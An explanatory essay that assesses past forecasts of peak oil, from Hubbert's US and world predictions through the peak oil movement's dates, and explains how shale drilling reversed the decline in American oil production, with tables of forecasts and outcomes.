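Hubbert's gas forecast was worse. American gas production did fall for a time in the 1970s, but from a much higher level than the 14 trillion cubic feet a year he had forecast. He later raised his forecast to a peak of about 18 trillion in 1975 and an ultimate recovery of 1,050 trillion, according to the conference abstract *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* (2014). Production has since exceeded 18 trillion a year too.

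Hubbert's world forecast failed on both quantity and date. By Smil's figures, world crude output was almost 14 percent higher in 2018 than in 2005, and the proven reserves that OPEC reported for 2025 are larger than Hubbert's entire estimate of ultimate recovery. In a later forecast he moved the peak to about 1995, which was still too early, and put it at 40 billion barrels a year, with an ultimate recovery of 2,000 billion. The 2014 abstract describes this forecast, too, as eclipsed by actual production, but that is wrong about the rate, since the world has never pumped 40 billion barrels of crude in a year.

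| Forecast | Hubbert's figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US oil: year of the peak | 1965 or 1970 | 1970, surpassed in 2018 |
| US oil: height of the peak | 3.0 billion barrels a year (higher case) | 3.5 billion |
| US oil: output in 2008 | about 1.0 billion barrels (worked example) | 1.8 billion |
| US oil: ultimate recovery | 150 to 200 billion barrels | 239 billion produced by 2021 |
| US gas | peak about 1970 at 14 trillion cubic feet a year | far higher, with new records since |
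| World oil | 1,250 billion barrels, peak about 2000 | still growing in 2018 |

### What Hubbert conceded

Many followers treated the single bell curve as a law. Deming reports that the US National Academy of Sciences called it a "mathematical proof" in a tribute after Hubbert's death. Mathematics can prove that production of a finite resource must eventually fall to zero, but not when, and Hubbert wrote that production could pass through "one or several maxima" first.

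Hubbert's own paper included the case of Illinois, where oil production peaked twice. Drillers there found the easy fields from about 1905 by studying rocks at the surface, and output then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 they began exploring with the seismograph, which can detect structures under the glacial debris that covers the state. Production rose to a second, much higher peak in 1940. Hubbert expected a third cycle, because geologists thought Illinois would ultimately yield about 4 billion barrels and drillers had produced less than half of that.

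Hubbert cited Ohio, where output had peaked around 1896, as an example of a state with a single long decline. Ohio has since also had a second production cycle. According to Deming, it produced over 27 million barrels in 2019, more than in the 1890s.

Hubbert also stated that his totals covered only oil that producers could extract "by present techniques". Those techniques recovered about a third of the oil underground. He thought any improvement over the next 10 or 15 years would come too slowly to affect the date of the peak, and he was right about that period.

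Hubbert did not predict that Americans would run out of liquid fuel. He wrote that industry could make it from other fossil fuels, which were far more abundant than crude oil. He estimated that American oil shale could yield 1 trillion barrels of oil, several times his estimate for crude. Oil shale is rock that producers must heat to make oil, unlike the shale formations that drillers now fracture. He also expected nuclear power to take over as oil declined.

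### Did shale refute the forecast?

Deming argues that Hubbert's theory was "effectively falsified" when American oil production began rising in 2009 and passed its old record in 2018. He adds that the method was flawed from the start. If a production curve can have several peaks, nobody can tell whether the latest is the last, so a forecast based on a single curve has little or no predictive value.

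Hubbert's biographer, Mason Inman, disagrees. In *The Oracle of Oil* (2016), he argues that the forecast's accuracy depends on what one expects of a prediction, and asks whether a useful forecast has to get every detail right. In Resilience's *M. King Hubbert* (2016), an interview about the book, he says Hubbert was not refuted, because oil from fracturing and tar sands is unconventional and conventional oil did reach a limit. He says elsewhere that Hubbert was mainly interested in conventional oil.

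Inman has a point about the recovery after 2008, because Hubbert stated the condition about present techniques in the original paper, which makes it part of the forecast. But the condition doesn't excuse the other errors, which appeared decades before the shale boom. Production peaked in 1970 at 17 percent above his curve, then declined more slowly than the curve did. Hubbert was also unusually well placed to imagine what fracturing might do. Inman notes that Hubbert was the first to explain correctly how it works, in the same year as the forecast.

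Deming is right that Hubbert could not have known that 1970 would be the final peak, and it was not. But Deming goes too far in denying the forecast any predictive value. Someone who believed Hubbert in 1956 would have expected American production to stop growing around 1970 and then decline for decades, and would have been roughly right for 38 years. Predicting a permanent decline would also have required assuming that no new technique would make oil recoverable from another kind of rock.

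### Does the curve fit other places?

One country is a small sample, but Brandt compared six simple curves with the production histories of 139 regions, ranging from American states to groups of countries. Three curves were symmetrical (a bell, two straight lines, and two exponential curves that meet in a sharp point), and the other three were lopsided versions of these. Because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well, he used a statistical score that penalises extra parameters.

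Only 16 of the 139 regions clearly fitted none of the six curves. Among the symmetrical curves, the bell fitted best in 59 regions, against 26 for each of the others. When Brandt allowed lopsided curves, the lopsided exponential fitted best in 25 regions and the bell in 14. So production usually rises and falls in something like a single hump, though often not a bell-shaped one.

Hubbert's assumption that output would fall as fast as it had risen was his least accurate. In 67 of the 74 regions that had passed their peak, output fell more slowly than it had risen. Weighted by production, the average rise was about 6 percent a year and the average fall about 2 percent. American oil production before shale followed the same pattern, so a forecaster could have corrected Hubbert's error about the decline with data from other regions.

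Brandt's test mostly measures how well curves fit past production, and a curve that fits well may still forecast poorly. He concludes that simple models can probably identify the decade of a peak if the estimate of ultimate recovery is right, but he is sceptical of claims to know the exact year.

Tests of how well Hubbert's method estimates ultimate recovery have given conflicting results. Sterman and Richardson (1983), in *An Experiment To Evaluate Methods For Estimating Fossil Fuel Resources*, built a simulated world in which they knew the true amount of oil. Hubbert's method came close to that amount as early as 20 years before the simulated peak, while the USGS method of the time, which assessed unexplored regions by their similarity to explored ones, overestimated it. Oil & Gas Journal's *HUBBERT'S UNRELIABILITY-1* found that Hubbert's method underestimated the totals for two real oil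 regions, the San Joaquin Valley in California and the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico. The method made no allowance for the growth of reserve estimates as fields age. The results from real regions are stronger evidence, since those from the simulation depend on its modellers' assumptions.

### The dispute with McKelvey

Hubbert's main opponent was Vincent McKelvey, a USGS geologist who became the agency's director in 1971. McKelvey believed that human ingenuity would keep increasing the supply of useful resources. In the 1960s, USGS estimates of American oil were several times Hubbert's.

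Zapp estimated that about 1.86 million square miles of the country had rocks that might contain oil. Exploring them with one well for every two square miles would take more than 5 billion feet of exploratory drilling. By the end of 1958, drillers had completed about 980 million feet, less than a fifth of that, and had found at least 100 billion barrels and perhaps 120 billion. If the remaining rock were equally rich, the total would be between 500 and 600 billion barrels.

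The argument depends mostly on the "if". Drillers test the most promising places first, so later wells should find less oil per foot. Zapp knew he could not say how rich the unexplored rock was, and he called any figure for it conjecture. McKelvey was less careful, and in a 1962 letter, which Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* (2005) quotes, he attributed an estimate of 590 billion barrels to Zapp and called it conservative. The estimate assumed that producers would recover half of the oil underground. McKelvey thought 75 to 85 percent more reasonable, which would raise the total to between 885 and 1,000 billion barrels.

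Hendricks, also at the USGS, gave a lower estimate in *Resources of Oil, Gas, and Natural-Gas Liquids in the United States* (1965). He estimated that about 1,600 billion barrels were originally underground and expected producers to recover about 400 billion of them. The agency later published a resource base of about 2,900 billion barrels of petroleum liquids, but only 52 billion of those were reserves, meaning they were identified and recoverable, so the larger figure did not measure future supply.

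For anyone planning for the 1970s or 1980s, Hubbert's figures were a much better guide than these estimates. According to the 2014 abstract, the USGS had said that domestic oil would meet projected consumption to the end of the century and beyond. Production peaked in 1970, and by 1973 imports had grown from 3.2 to 6.2 million barrels a day. In October of that year Arab producers stopped shipping oil to the United States, and the price quadrupled. Zapp's optimism had depended on drillers having enough incentive, but the long decline in production continued even with the very large incentive of the higher price.

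Over a longer period, both Hubbert's and McKelvey's estimates look wrong. The United States had produced 239 billion barrels by 2021 and had 46 billion of proved reserves at the end of 2024. Without counting production in the years between, that already adds up to 285 billion, far above Hubbert's totals and about half of McKelvey's lower one. In 1956 the US Department of the Interior had called 300 billion barrels a reasonable estimate of ultimate recovery, and the oil economist Richard Gonzalez cited that figure the following year against forecasts of 150 to 200 billion.

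In 1977 President Jimmy Carter's new administration forced McKelvey out. Carter told the country that oil and gas were "simply running out" and that world oil production could probably grow for only another six to eight years. That forecast was also wrong. According to the 2014 abstract, officials used Hubbert's forecasts to argue against subsidies for domestic exploration. James Schlesinger, Carter's energy secretary, told Inman that the administration took the idea of limits to oil seriously but did not base its policy wholly on Hubbert's work.

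### Hubbert's politics

Deming attributes part of Hubbert's error to ideology. In the early 1930s Hubbert helped found Technocracy, a movement that wanted engineers to run the economy and energy certificates to replace money. The manual he wrote for it in 1934 already contained a bell-shaped curve for the exploitation of minerals. Deming calls the movement's programme totalitarian and argues that it kept Hubbert from seeing what markets and inventors could do.

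This may help explain why Hubbert kept his estimate of 200 billion total barrels for so long, but it doesn't affect whether the estimate was right. Analysts at Chase Manhattan Bank, who did not share his wish to abolish money, forecast a peak in the same year.

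## Did world oil production peak when forecasters said it would?

Hubbert's successful forecast for the United States encouraged other geologists to try his method on the world. In March 1998 two of them, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, predicted in *The End of Cheap Oil* that world production of conventional oil would begin to decline before 2010. Each had worked in the oil industry for more than 40 years, and their *Scientific American* article started a movement that expected the peak within a few years. Production of total liquids instead grew from about 85 million barrels a day in 2006 and 2007 to about 105 million in 2025. Production of conventional oil has grown much less, and the movement's defenders say their forecasts were about conventional oil.

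### How Campbell and Laherrère reached their date

At the start of 1998, official statistics showed proved reserves of 1,020 billion barrels, or 43 years of production at the then-current rate. Campbell and Laherrère thought this figure was too high and its growth since 1980 was an illusion.

Part of the growth in reported reserves came from six of OPEC's 11 members, which raised their figures by 42 to 197 percent in the late 1980s. The increases added 287 billion barrels without any major discovery, at a time when larger reserves entitled a member to export more. Campbell and Laherrère accepted that the older figures had been too cautious, but thought the increases were too large.

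Revised estimates for old fields also added to reserves, and Campbell and Laherrère corrected for this by backdating the revisions to the year each field was discovered. Suppose explorers find a field in 1960 and expect 1 billion barrels from it, and engineers raise the estimate to 1.5 billion in 1995. Official statistics show half a billion barrels of new reserves in 1995, which makes it look as if exploration is going well. Backdated statistics count the extra oil in 1960, when the field was found.

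When revisions to reserve estimates are backdated to the year each field was found, discoveries peak in the early 1960s. In the 1990s companies were finding about 7 billion barrels a year and pumping more than three times as much. Campbell and Laherrère extended the falling trend in discoveries and estimated that explorers would find about 150 billion more barrels. They estimated that known fields still held about 850 billion, and the world had already used 800 billion.

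To date the peak, they assumed, as Hubbert had, that production starts to fall when about half the oil is gone. They put the total at 1,800 billion barrels, so the world would pass the halfway point of 900 billion in about 2002. They predicted a peak in the first decade of the century and argued that a larger total would not delay it much. Even the geologist John Edwards, whose estimate of the remaining oil was twice theirs, expected a peak in 2020.

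Backdating, which credits extra barrels to the year their field was discovered, is the right way to judge whether exploration is succeeding, but it doesn't change how much oil is there to be pumped. If engineers keep raising their estimates for old fields, the backdated curve keeps rising too, and a total extrapolated from it will be too low. Campbell and Laherrère expected the estimates to rise little, because they used middle estimates that were as likely to be too high as too low.

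The USGS took the opposite view in 2000 and expected 730 billion barrels of such growth by 2025. In an early check, Bentley, Miller and colleagues (2009) reported in *Comparison of global oil supply forecasts* that 28 percent of the growth had appeared after 27 percent of the forecast period. New discoveries were well behind schedule, with 21 percent of the expected oil found after 40 percent of the period. So the USGS was right about old fields, and Campbell and Laherrère were right that new ones would fall short.

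Their halfway rule did badly. Crude production rose from 23.6 billion barrels a year when they wrote to 27.3 billion in 2025. The world has pumped roughly 700 billion barrels since then and about 1,500 billion in all. If their total were correct, output should have been falling for two decades, and only 300 billion barrels would remain, enough for 11 years at the current rate. Some of the 1,500 billion is unconventional oil, which they had left out, but there was so little of it in 2002 that excluding it hardly changes when the world passed the halfway point of 900 billion.

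### Deffeyes and Simmons

Kenneth Deffeyes, a Princeton geologist and former colleague of Hubbert's, made a more exact prediction. In *Hubbert's Peak* (2001), he applied Hubbert's straight-line method to world production, estimated that 2,120 billion barrels would ultimately be recovered, and put the peak at about 2005. He wrote that there was "nothing plausible that could postpone the peak until 2009". Bentley and colleagues object that world production had stopped following the logistic curve in the 1970s, when high prices cut demand, so a forecast based on that curve was bound to be inaccurate.

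Deffeyes still maintained in a later book that world oil production would never surpass its mid-decade peak, according to Reason's *Hubbert's Peak Refuted*. World crude output has since passed that peak by a wide margin.

In *Twilight in the Desert* (2005), the investment banker Matthew Simmons used engineers' technical papers to argue that Saudi Arabia's giant fields were ageing and that the world could not count on them for growth. In October 2006 he said that world production might have peaked the previous December, though he cautioned that a peak is clear only "through a rear view mirror". Simmons was right that outsiders could not check the Saudi figures, but this secrecy made the date of a peak uncertain without making an early peak more likely. Saudi output has since exceeded its 2005 level.

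### The Hirsch report

*Peaking of World Oil Production* (Hirsch, Bezdek and Wendling, 2005), a study for the US Department of Energy, examined how long the world would need to prepare for a peak, without committing to a year for it. Americans would take 10 to 15 years to replace half their cars at the normal rate, and substitutes such as liquid fuel from coal would need 10 to 20 years of accelerated effort to matter on a world scale. The study compared crash programmes that began 20 years before the peak, 10 years before it and at the peak itself. It concluded that governments had to start more than a decade before the peak.

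This argument holds even if the predicted date was wrong, as long as a peak within 20 years was a serious possibility and starting too late would cost far more than starting too early. Hirsch and colleagues admitted that most earlier predictions had been wrong, but many of their readers did not.

They also overstated their case. They wrote that even the most optimistic forecasts put the peak less than 25 years away, but their own list included the energy economist Michael Lynch, who saw "no visible peak". They also used the 48 contiguous American states, where production had fallen despite much higher prices and better drilling technology, as a model for the world. They inferred that neither higher prices nor better technology would produce much more conventional oil after a world peak. That may still be right for conventional oil. But within a few years shale drilling reversed the decline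 in those same states, so the comparison was a poor guide to total supply.

### The UK review of 2009

In the UK Energy Research Centre's review, Bentley and colleagues compared 14 models of world oil supply, nine of which showed a peak before 2030. They traced the disagreement mainly to assumptions about how much conventional oil would ultimately be recovered and how fast production would fall after the peak.

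The rate of decline matters because, for a given total, every barrel pumped before the peak is unavailable afterwards. A forecaster can therefore postpone the peak by accepting a steeper fall later. In 2003, for example, the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) let production grow by about 2 percent a year until the remaining oil equalled ten years of output. After that, production in its model had to drop by about 10 percent every year. That is much steeper than the average decline of 5.6 percent a year that IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025) reports for conventional oilfields past their peak, and world output should fall more slowly than its ageing fields because new ones keep opening. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing countries.)

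*Oil futures*, a journal article based on the same comparison, found that even large differences in the assumed size of the resource changed the date of the peak relatively little.

Bentley and colleagues concluded that a peak in conventional oil was "very likely" before 2030 and "probable" before 2020. The centre's main report was more cautious, describing a peak before 2030 as likely and one before 2020 as a significant risk. Both specified the type of oil and gave a range of dates, whereas Deffeyes had given a single year.

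### Forecasts from both camps

Bentley and colleagues list 16 forecasts made from 1995 to 2005 that gave a date for the peak, and 15 of them put it between 2004 and 2020. Forecasters who expected no peak before 2030 appear in a separate list, so the count does not show that most experts expected a peak by 2020.

Even within one organization, views could differ or change quickly. A year before the USGS published the large resource estimates that optimists relied on, Magoon, a geologist at the agency, expected a peak around 2010. In its 1998 outlook, the IEA forecast a peak in 2014, but by 2000 it expected none before 2020. The consultancy Cambridge Energy Research Associates (CERA), a prominent critic of the peak oil movement, moved its forecast from "after 2020" in 2004 to 2035 in 2006 and then to "not before 2017" in 2008, according to *The End of Peak Oil*.

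The table compares eight forecasts with what happened. It draws on lists by Bentley and colleagues and by Hirsch and colleagues, and takes the EIA's forecast from Linden (1998), *Flaws seen in resource models behind crisis forecasts for oil supply, price*. Bakhtiari worked for the National Iranian Oil Company. Production levels are in millions of barrels a day.

| Forecast | What it counted | Peak | Level | Outcome through 2025 |
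|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | Conventional oil | Before 2010 | No single figure | Roughly level, no steep decline |
| EIA, 1998 | Total liquids | None by 2020 | 116 in 2020 | 105 in 2025 |
| Magoon (USGS), 1999 | Probably conventional oil | About 2010 | Not given | Roughly level, no steep decline |
| IEA, 2000 | Conventional oil and natural gas liquids | None by 2020 | 103 in 2020 | About 80 in 2024 (estimated below) |
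| Lynch, 2003 | Not specified | None visible | Not given | No lasting decline in total liquids |
| Bakhtiari, 2004 | Unclear | 2006–07 | 81 | Total liquids reached 105 |
| CERA, 2004 | Conventional and unconventional oil | After 2020 | Not given | No lasting decline in total liquids |
| Deffeyes, 2005 | All oil | 2005 | Not given | Crude 14 percent higher by 2018 |

The optimists did better on dates, but their forecasts of how much oil the world would use or produce were far too high. In 1998 the EIA expected demand to reach 116 million barrels a day in 2020, but demand was still well below that in 2025. The IEA's forecast for conventional oil production was worse, at more than 20 million barrels a day too high.

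The optimists' better record on dates is also partly due to timing because, as Bentley and colleagues point out, events will refute a pessimistic forecast sooner than an optimistic one. Lynch gave no peak date that could be tested, but anyone who accepted his view in 2003 would have been right about total supply for at least 22 years.

### Did conventional oil peak around 2006?

In *Peak Oil, 20 Years Later* (Bardi, 2018), the physical chemist Ugo Bardi, a member of the peak oil movement, accepts that the forecasters missed the date of the world peak and misjudged unconventional oil, but calls their work a valuable warning. Others say the forecasters did not miss the date, because conventional oil peaked between 2005 and 2008. They can cite the IEA, which declared in late 2010 that conventional oil had peaked in 2006, according to Resilience's *Global oil risks in the early 21st century*.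 Two years earlier, the agency had expected conventional crude production to grow by another 5 million barrels a day and level off by 2030.

More recent IEA figures allow a rough test. Conventional fields supplied 97 percent of the world's oil in 2000 and 77 percent in 2024. Converting these shares into barrels requires figures for total output. Linden puts world production of total liquids at about 72 million barrels a day in 1996, and Hirsch and colleagues put consumption at just under 80 million in 2003, so 76 million is a reasonable estimate for 2000. For 2024 the table uses 104 million, slightly less than OPEC's consumption figure for 2025.

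| Million barrels a day (estimates) | 2000 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total liquids | 76 | 104 | +28 |
| Conventional | 74 | 80 | +6 |
| Unconventional | 2 | 24 | +22 |

These totals include biofuels and refinery gains (the volume crude gains when it is refined), which the IEA may not count as oil output. Leaving them out would reduce the conventional figures to about 72 million in 2000 and 76 million in 2024, which is still an increase. With these shares, conventional output could have fallen only if total output had grown by less than 26 percent, and it grew by more than 30 percent.

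Conventional fields produced slightly more in 2024 than in 2000, but they supplied only about a fifth of the growth in world production. Figures for two years cannot show whether output was higher in between. The IEA also counts natural gas liquids as conventional production. If these grew, conventional crude alone may have peaked in 2006 and fallen a little since, but the figures don't establish that.

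Laherrère himself dated the peak later. In 2015 he forecast that conventional crude would peak between 2015 and 2018 at about 73 million barrels a day, and all liquids around 2020 at about 94 million, according to *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption* (2016). The forecast for all liquids has already failed.

The IEA's shares do rule out the decline that was supposed to follow the peak. In their earlier country models, Campbell and Laherrère assumed that production would fall after the peak at the depletion rate, which is yearly production divided by the oil that remains. For the world at its halfway point, that would be about 24 billion barrels out of 900 billion, or 2.7 percent a year. At that rate, crude output would have fallen from about 70 million barrels a day in 2007 to 44 million by 2024. Actual conventional output was over 30 million barrels a day higher, a gap much too large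 for natural gas liquids to explain. Output stayed close to a plateau, so the forecast of a peak and a long decline was at best half right.

A peak in conventional oil production also does not show that the world would run short of oil, because consumers can use any liquid that refiners can turn into fuel. Laherrère (2008) recognised this in *Revisiting “The End of Cheap Oil”*, calling the restriction to conventional oil the main weakness of the 1998 article.

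The article estimated that producers would extract 700 billion barrels of unconventional oil over the following 60 years. That averages 32 million barrels a day, more than they produced in 2024. Campbell and Laherrère's mistake was to think that the industry could not find the time and money to expand this production quickly enough.

Official forecasters made the same mistake even later. In 2008 the IEA expected unconventional sources to yield 8.8 million barrels a day by 2030, according to UKERC's *Models of Global Oil Supply for the Period 2008-2030* (2009). The IEA defined unconventional oil somewhat differently then, but the world was producing more than twice that amount by 2024.

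### Was oil still cheap after 2005?

Campbell and Laherrère also predicted "radical increases in oil prices", and on this they were much more accurate than their critics. The prediction looked wrong at first, as oil fell to about $10 a barrel by the end of 1998, and Laherrère recalls that people considered the two of them crazy.

In the same year, the EIA projected a price of about $20 a barrel through 2020, in 1996 dollars. Linden, a chemical engineer and a leading critic of the pessimists, endorsed this outlook and wrote that the world would probably "still be swimming in oil in 2020". The price rose almost fivefold between 2003 and 2008, reaching $147 in July 2008, and averaged more than $100 in each year from 2011 to 2013. Even in 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's travel, it averaged about $42, compared with the EIA's projection of about $33 in 2020 dollars.

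The EIA's errors on price and demand were connected. It expected the world to want 116 million barrels a day at $20 a barrel, but the price rose to several times that and people bought less. CERA was also too optimistic. In 2005, shortly before the steepest part of the price rise, it predicted that supply would grow faster than demand over the next five years.

High prices were not proof of depletion, because demand was growing quickly in Asia and governments controlled access to much of the cheapest oil. But the pessimists' explanation fits some of the evidence. Conventional output barely grew while the price quintupled, which is hard to reconcile with the optimists' expectation of abundant oil at $20. By 2008 OPEC was assuming a price of $70 to $90 until 2030, partly because it believed fuel from oil sands, gas or coal would cost more than $70 a barrel to produce. If additional supply has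 to come from such sources, prices can stay high even when oil is plentiful.

The damage was smaller than the movement had feared. Hallock, Wu and colleagues (2013) suggest that the price surge may have contributed to the recession that began around the same time, but the collapse in housing and banking would have caused a severe one anyway. Although the world was using more oil than ever, prices fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2015 instead of continuing to climb as the oil ran down.

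## How did shale reverse the American decline?

American drillers produced much of the extra oil that brought prices down in 2014. U.S. crude output more than doubled in the ten years after its 2008 low. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from Rigzone's *EIA Still Sees USA Oil Output Falling Next Year*, and the 2026 forecast comes from the EIA's October *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026).

| Year | Million barrels a day | Billion barrels a year |
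|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 9.6 | 3.5 |
| 2008 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 2018 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 12.9 | 4.7 |
| 2024 | 13.2 | 4.8 |
| 2025 | 13.7 | 5.0 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 13.9 | 5.1 |

The EIA put American oil production at a record 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, revised up from 13.6 million. Shale accounted for about 9.7 million of that, according to an EIA projection reported by BusinessWorld. All other American oil came to about 4.0 million barrels a day, less than the country's total production in 2008, so shale supplied all the growth since then and also offset a decline in other oil.

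### How a well gets oil out of shale

Oil forms when heat and pressure transform the remains of plankton buried in mud. The mud hardens into shale, and some of the oil seeps out into more porous rock, where it collects in the pools that ordinary wells tap. Much of the oil stays in the shale because the rock's pores are tiny and poorly connected.

Engineers describe the flow with Darcy's law:

q = kAΔp / (μL).

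Here q is the flow of oil, k the permeability of the rock, A the area through which oil enters the well, Δp the difference in pressure, μ the oil's viscosity, and L the distance the oil has to travel. Shale can be 100,000 times less permeable than good reservoir rock. A driller can do little to change k but can increase A and reduce L.

In a layer of shale 30 metres thick, a vertical hole 20 centimetres wide touches about 19 square metres of rock. If the driller turns the bit and continues sideways through the layer for 2 kilometres, the hole touches about 1,260 square metres. The crew then pumps in water and sand at a pressure high enough to crack the rock, treating one section of the well at a time. When the pressure drops, the sand holds the cracks open. If the crew makes 100 cracks, each 200 metres long and as high as the layer, their faces add 1.2 million square metres, over 60,000 times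 the area of the vertical hole. With the cracks 20 metres apart, oil between them travels at most 10 metres through the shale.

Hubbert's work helps explain why fracturing and horizontal drilling work so well together. He showed that cracks open in the direction in which the rock is least compressed. Deep underground, that direction is usually horizontal, so the cracks are vertical and a horizontal well can cut across many of them.

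The same geometry makes output fall quickly, because the oil nearest the cracks comes out first and later oil has to travel further through the tight rock. In this phase, a well's total output grows roughly in proportion to the square root of time. A well that produces 100,000 barrels in its first year would produce about 41,000 in its second and 32,000 in its third.

### From gas wells to the Permian

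Companies had fractured wells commercially since 1949, and in the 1980s they drilled horizontal oil wells in the Austin Chalk, a limestone formation in Texas. After the gas shortages of the 1970s, the federal government paid for research on Appalachian shale, including early horizontal wells and ways to map underground cracks. From 1980 it also gave a tax credit for gas from unconventional sources.

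The Texas company Mitchell Energy drilled its first well into the Barnett Shale near Fort Worth in 1981 and spent most of the next two decades trying to make such wells profitable. Bob Fryklund of S&P Global told a 2026 industry conference that the early shale wells "were science experiments" (World Oil, *URTeC 2026*, 2026). Around 1998, Mitchell's engineers switched from a gel-based fracturing fluid to one made mostly of water, which cost less and produced more gas. Devon Energy bought the company in 2002 and combined this method with horizontal drilling.

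Many engineers doubted that the method would work for oil, which flows through tiny pores much less easily than gas does. The first large success was in the Bakken formation of Montana and North Dakota, where companies drilled a layer of tight siltstone and dolomite between two layers of shale. North Dakota's output rose from about 0.1 million barrels a day in 2005 to more than 1 million in 2014.

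The Permian Basin of western Texas and southeastern New Mexico had been producing oil since the 1920s and seemed to be late in its productive life. In the early 2010s, companies began drilling horizontally into its several stacked oil-bearing layers. The basin's output grew from about 1 million barrels a day in 2008 to 6.6 million in 2025, almost half of the country's total, according to JPT's *EIA Predicts Near-Term US Production To Remain Near 2025 Levels*.

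### What caused the boom?

People credit the shale boom to new techniques, high oil prices after 2005, cheap credit, private mineral ownership, and existing pipelines. Texas had all five around 2010, so it can't show on its own which ones mattered. Times and places that lacked one or more of them give better evidence.

High prices had not been enough in the past. In 1981 oil cost more than $100 a barrel in today's money and American companies were running a record 4,000-plus drilling rigs, yet output from the 48 contiguous states barely changed. Later, high prices were not always necessary. In 2018 production passed its 1970 record with oil at about two-thirds of its 2011–2013 average price. Between 1981 and 2018, though, prices near $100 paid for thousands of wells, and companies learned from them how to drill more cheaply. Mitchell's breakthrough came when gas was cheap, so the invention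 did not require a price boom, but its rapid spread to oil probably did.

Cheap credit also affected how fast output grew. Interest rates were close to zero from the end of 2008 to the end of 2015, which made it easy for small companies to borrow. But output still grew by about a million barrels a day in 2023, when the Federal Reserve had raised its main rate above 5 percent.

American landowners often own the oil beneath their land, so a small company with an untested idea can lease a few farms without asking a government for access. This probably made the first experiments happen sooner. Private ownership was not essential once the methods existed, since most of New Mexico's oil comes from federal and state land, and companies in Argentina have expanded shale production even though the provinces own the oil. Existing pipelines mattered even less. North Dakota had too few, and companies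 sent most of its oil out by train at the height of the boom.

The techniques are the only factor that every successful shale region had and the 1981 boom lacked. The other factors help explain why the United States went first and why production grew so quickly.

### Who paid for it

Investors lost a great deal of money. The consultancy Deloitte estimated in 2020 that the American shale industry had spent about $300 billion more than it took in over the preceding decade, and had written off more than $450 billion of invested capital. More than 190 companies had gone bankrupt. Boards rewarded managers for raising output, and the companies' combined growth helped depress the price each received.

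Some sceptics concluded that shale was a bubble and that production would collapse once investors stopped covering the losses. Around 2020, investors began to demand dividends and debt repayment instead of growth, but production later reached new records. Drivers in the 2010s got cheaper oil partly at shareholders' expense, but those losses don't mean that shale oil is always unprofitable.

Profit margins on new shale wells are often thin. In a March 2026 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, oil executives said a new well needs an oil price of $69 a barrel to break even in the Midland Basin and $63 in the Delaware Basin, the two main parts of the Permian. The EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) compares these figures with an average American oil price of $65 in 2025, at which a typical new Midland well would have lost money. In an earlier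 survey that JPT cites, the Midland figure was $61.

### Could forecasters have foreseen it?

Geologists had known since the 1950s that the Bakken held oil, but their estimate of how much companies could extract rose sharply. In 1995 the USGS put that amount at 151 million barrels. Its 2008 estimate was about 3.65 billion, and its 2013 estimate was 7.4 billion for the Bakken and the Three Forks formation beneath it combined.

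Official forecasters did not expect the growth. In its 2005 outlook, the EIA projected that American crude production would peak at 6.2 million barrels a day in 2009 and fall to 4.7 million by 2025. Even the 2010 edition, published after the recovery had begun, projected a rise to only a little over 6 million barrels a day in the late 2020s.

The 2005 projection for 2025 was too low by 9 million barrels a day because it allowed for almost no production from a new source. It was a reasonable forecast of non-shale production, which came to about 4.0 million barrels a day.

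Some signs of the shale boom were visible by 2005. Gas production from the Barnett was growing fast, and companies had been drilling successful horizontal wells in the Montana part of the Bakken since 2000. In 1999, Leigh Price, a USGS geochemist, had estimated that the Bakken shales had generated about 400 billion barrels of oil, and he thought producers might recover as much as half. But there were also good reasons to doubt such claims. Companies had been promising since the 1970s to make oil from Colorado's oil shale, a rock that must be heated to produce oil, and Exxon had abandoned its largest project there in 1982. Price's view of recovery also proved far too optimistic. According to World Oil, producers still recover less than 10 percent of the oil in the shale they drill.

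Nobody could therefore have deduced 13.7 million barrels a day from what geologists knew in 2005, but a forecaster could have said that a very large amount of oil was in the ground, that one extraction method was working for gas, and that the projection would be much too low if that method also worked for oil. A range that allowed for this possibility would have been more useful than a single projection.

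### Replacing a third of production every year

The IEA estimates that if companies stopped investing, production of tight oil and shale gas would fall by more than 35 percent within 12 months and by a further 15 percent in the following year. The United States produces about 10 million barrels a day of shale oil, so at the first-year rate of decline, companies must add about 3.5 million barrels a day of new production every year to keep output level. That is roughly what the United Arab Emirates was pumping before the 2026 war with Iran.

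The number of wells this takes depends on how much oil each one produces. Bob Brackett, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, says that wells in the Delaware Basin yield 300,000 barrels in two years, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *URTeC Speakers Debate Whether U.S. Shale Industry has Peaked* (2026). If their output follows the square-root rule, about 212,000 of those barrels come in the first year, or 580 a day. Companies drilling at a steady pace would need about 6,000 such wells a year to add 3.5 million barrels a day. If the average new well produced 10 percent less, they would need almost 700 more wells a year.

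The task also grows with success. When shale produced 2 million barrels a day, new wells had to replace only 0.7 million a year, and anything above that was growth. Let N be the new production that companies add each year and d the share of existing production that disappears. Output stops growing when the two are equal, which happens at

N/d.

If new wells add 3.5 million barrels a day each year (N) and existing output declines by 35% a year (d), total output settles at 10 million barrels a day. If companies can add 4 million, it settles at about 11.4 million. The model somewhat overstates the decline, because older wells decline more slowly than new ones. Output should therefore plateau when companies drill at a constant rate, even if they have plenty of good sites left.

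### Forecasts of shale's own peak

Because output from shale wells declines quickly, several forecasters expected the boom to be short. In *Drill, Baby, Drill* (2013), the geologist David Hughes predicted that American tight oil would peak in 2017 at 2.3 million barrels a day and fall back to its 2012 level by 2019. By 2019 companies were producing more than three times his predicted peak. Hughes had counted the drilling sites left in the Bakken and in the Eagle Ford, a formation in southern Texas, but much of the later growth came from the Permian. Wells also became longer and more productive. The EIA had the same decline data and made a similar mistake in 2013, when it projected a peak of about 2.8 million barrels a day around 2020. Actual production at that time was more than twice as high.

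The EIA keeps forecasting an imminent plateau, but output has kept growing slowly and steadily, World Oil reports. In August 2025 the agency expected American output to fall to 13.28 million barrels a day in 2026, according to Transport Topics' *US Oil Output to Slip in 2026 as Price Decline Slows Drilling*. It now expects 13.9 million. Its forecasts for 2027 have changed even more.

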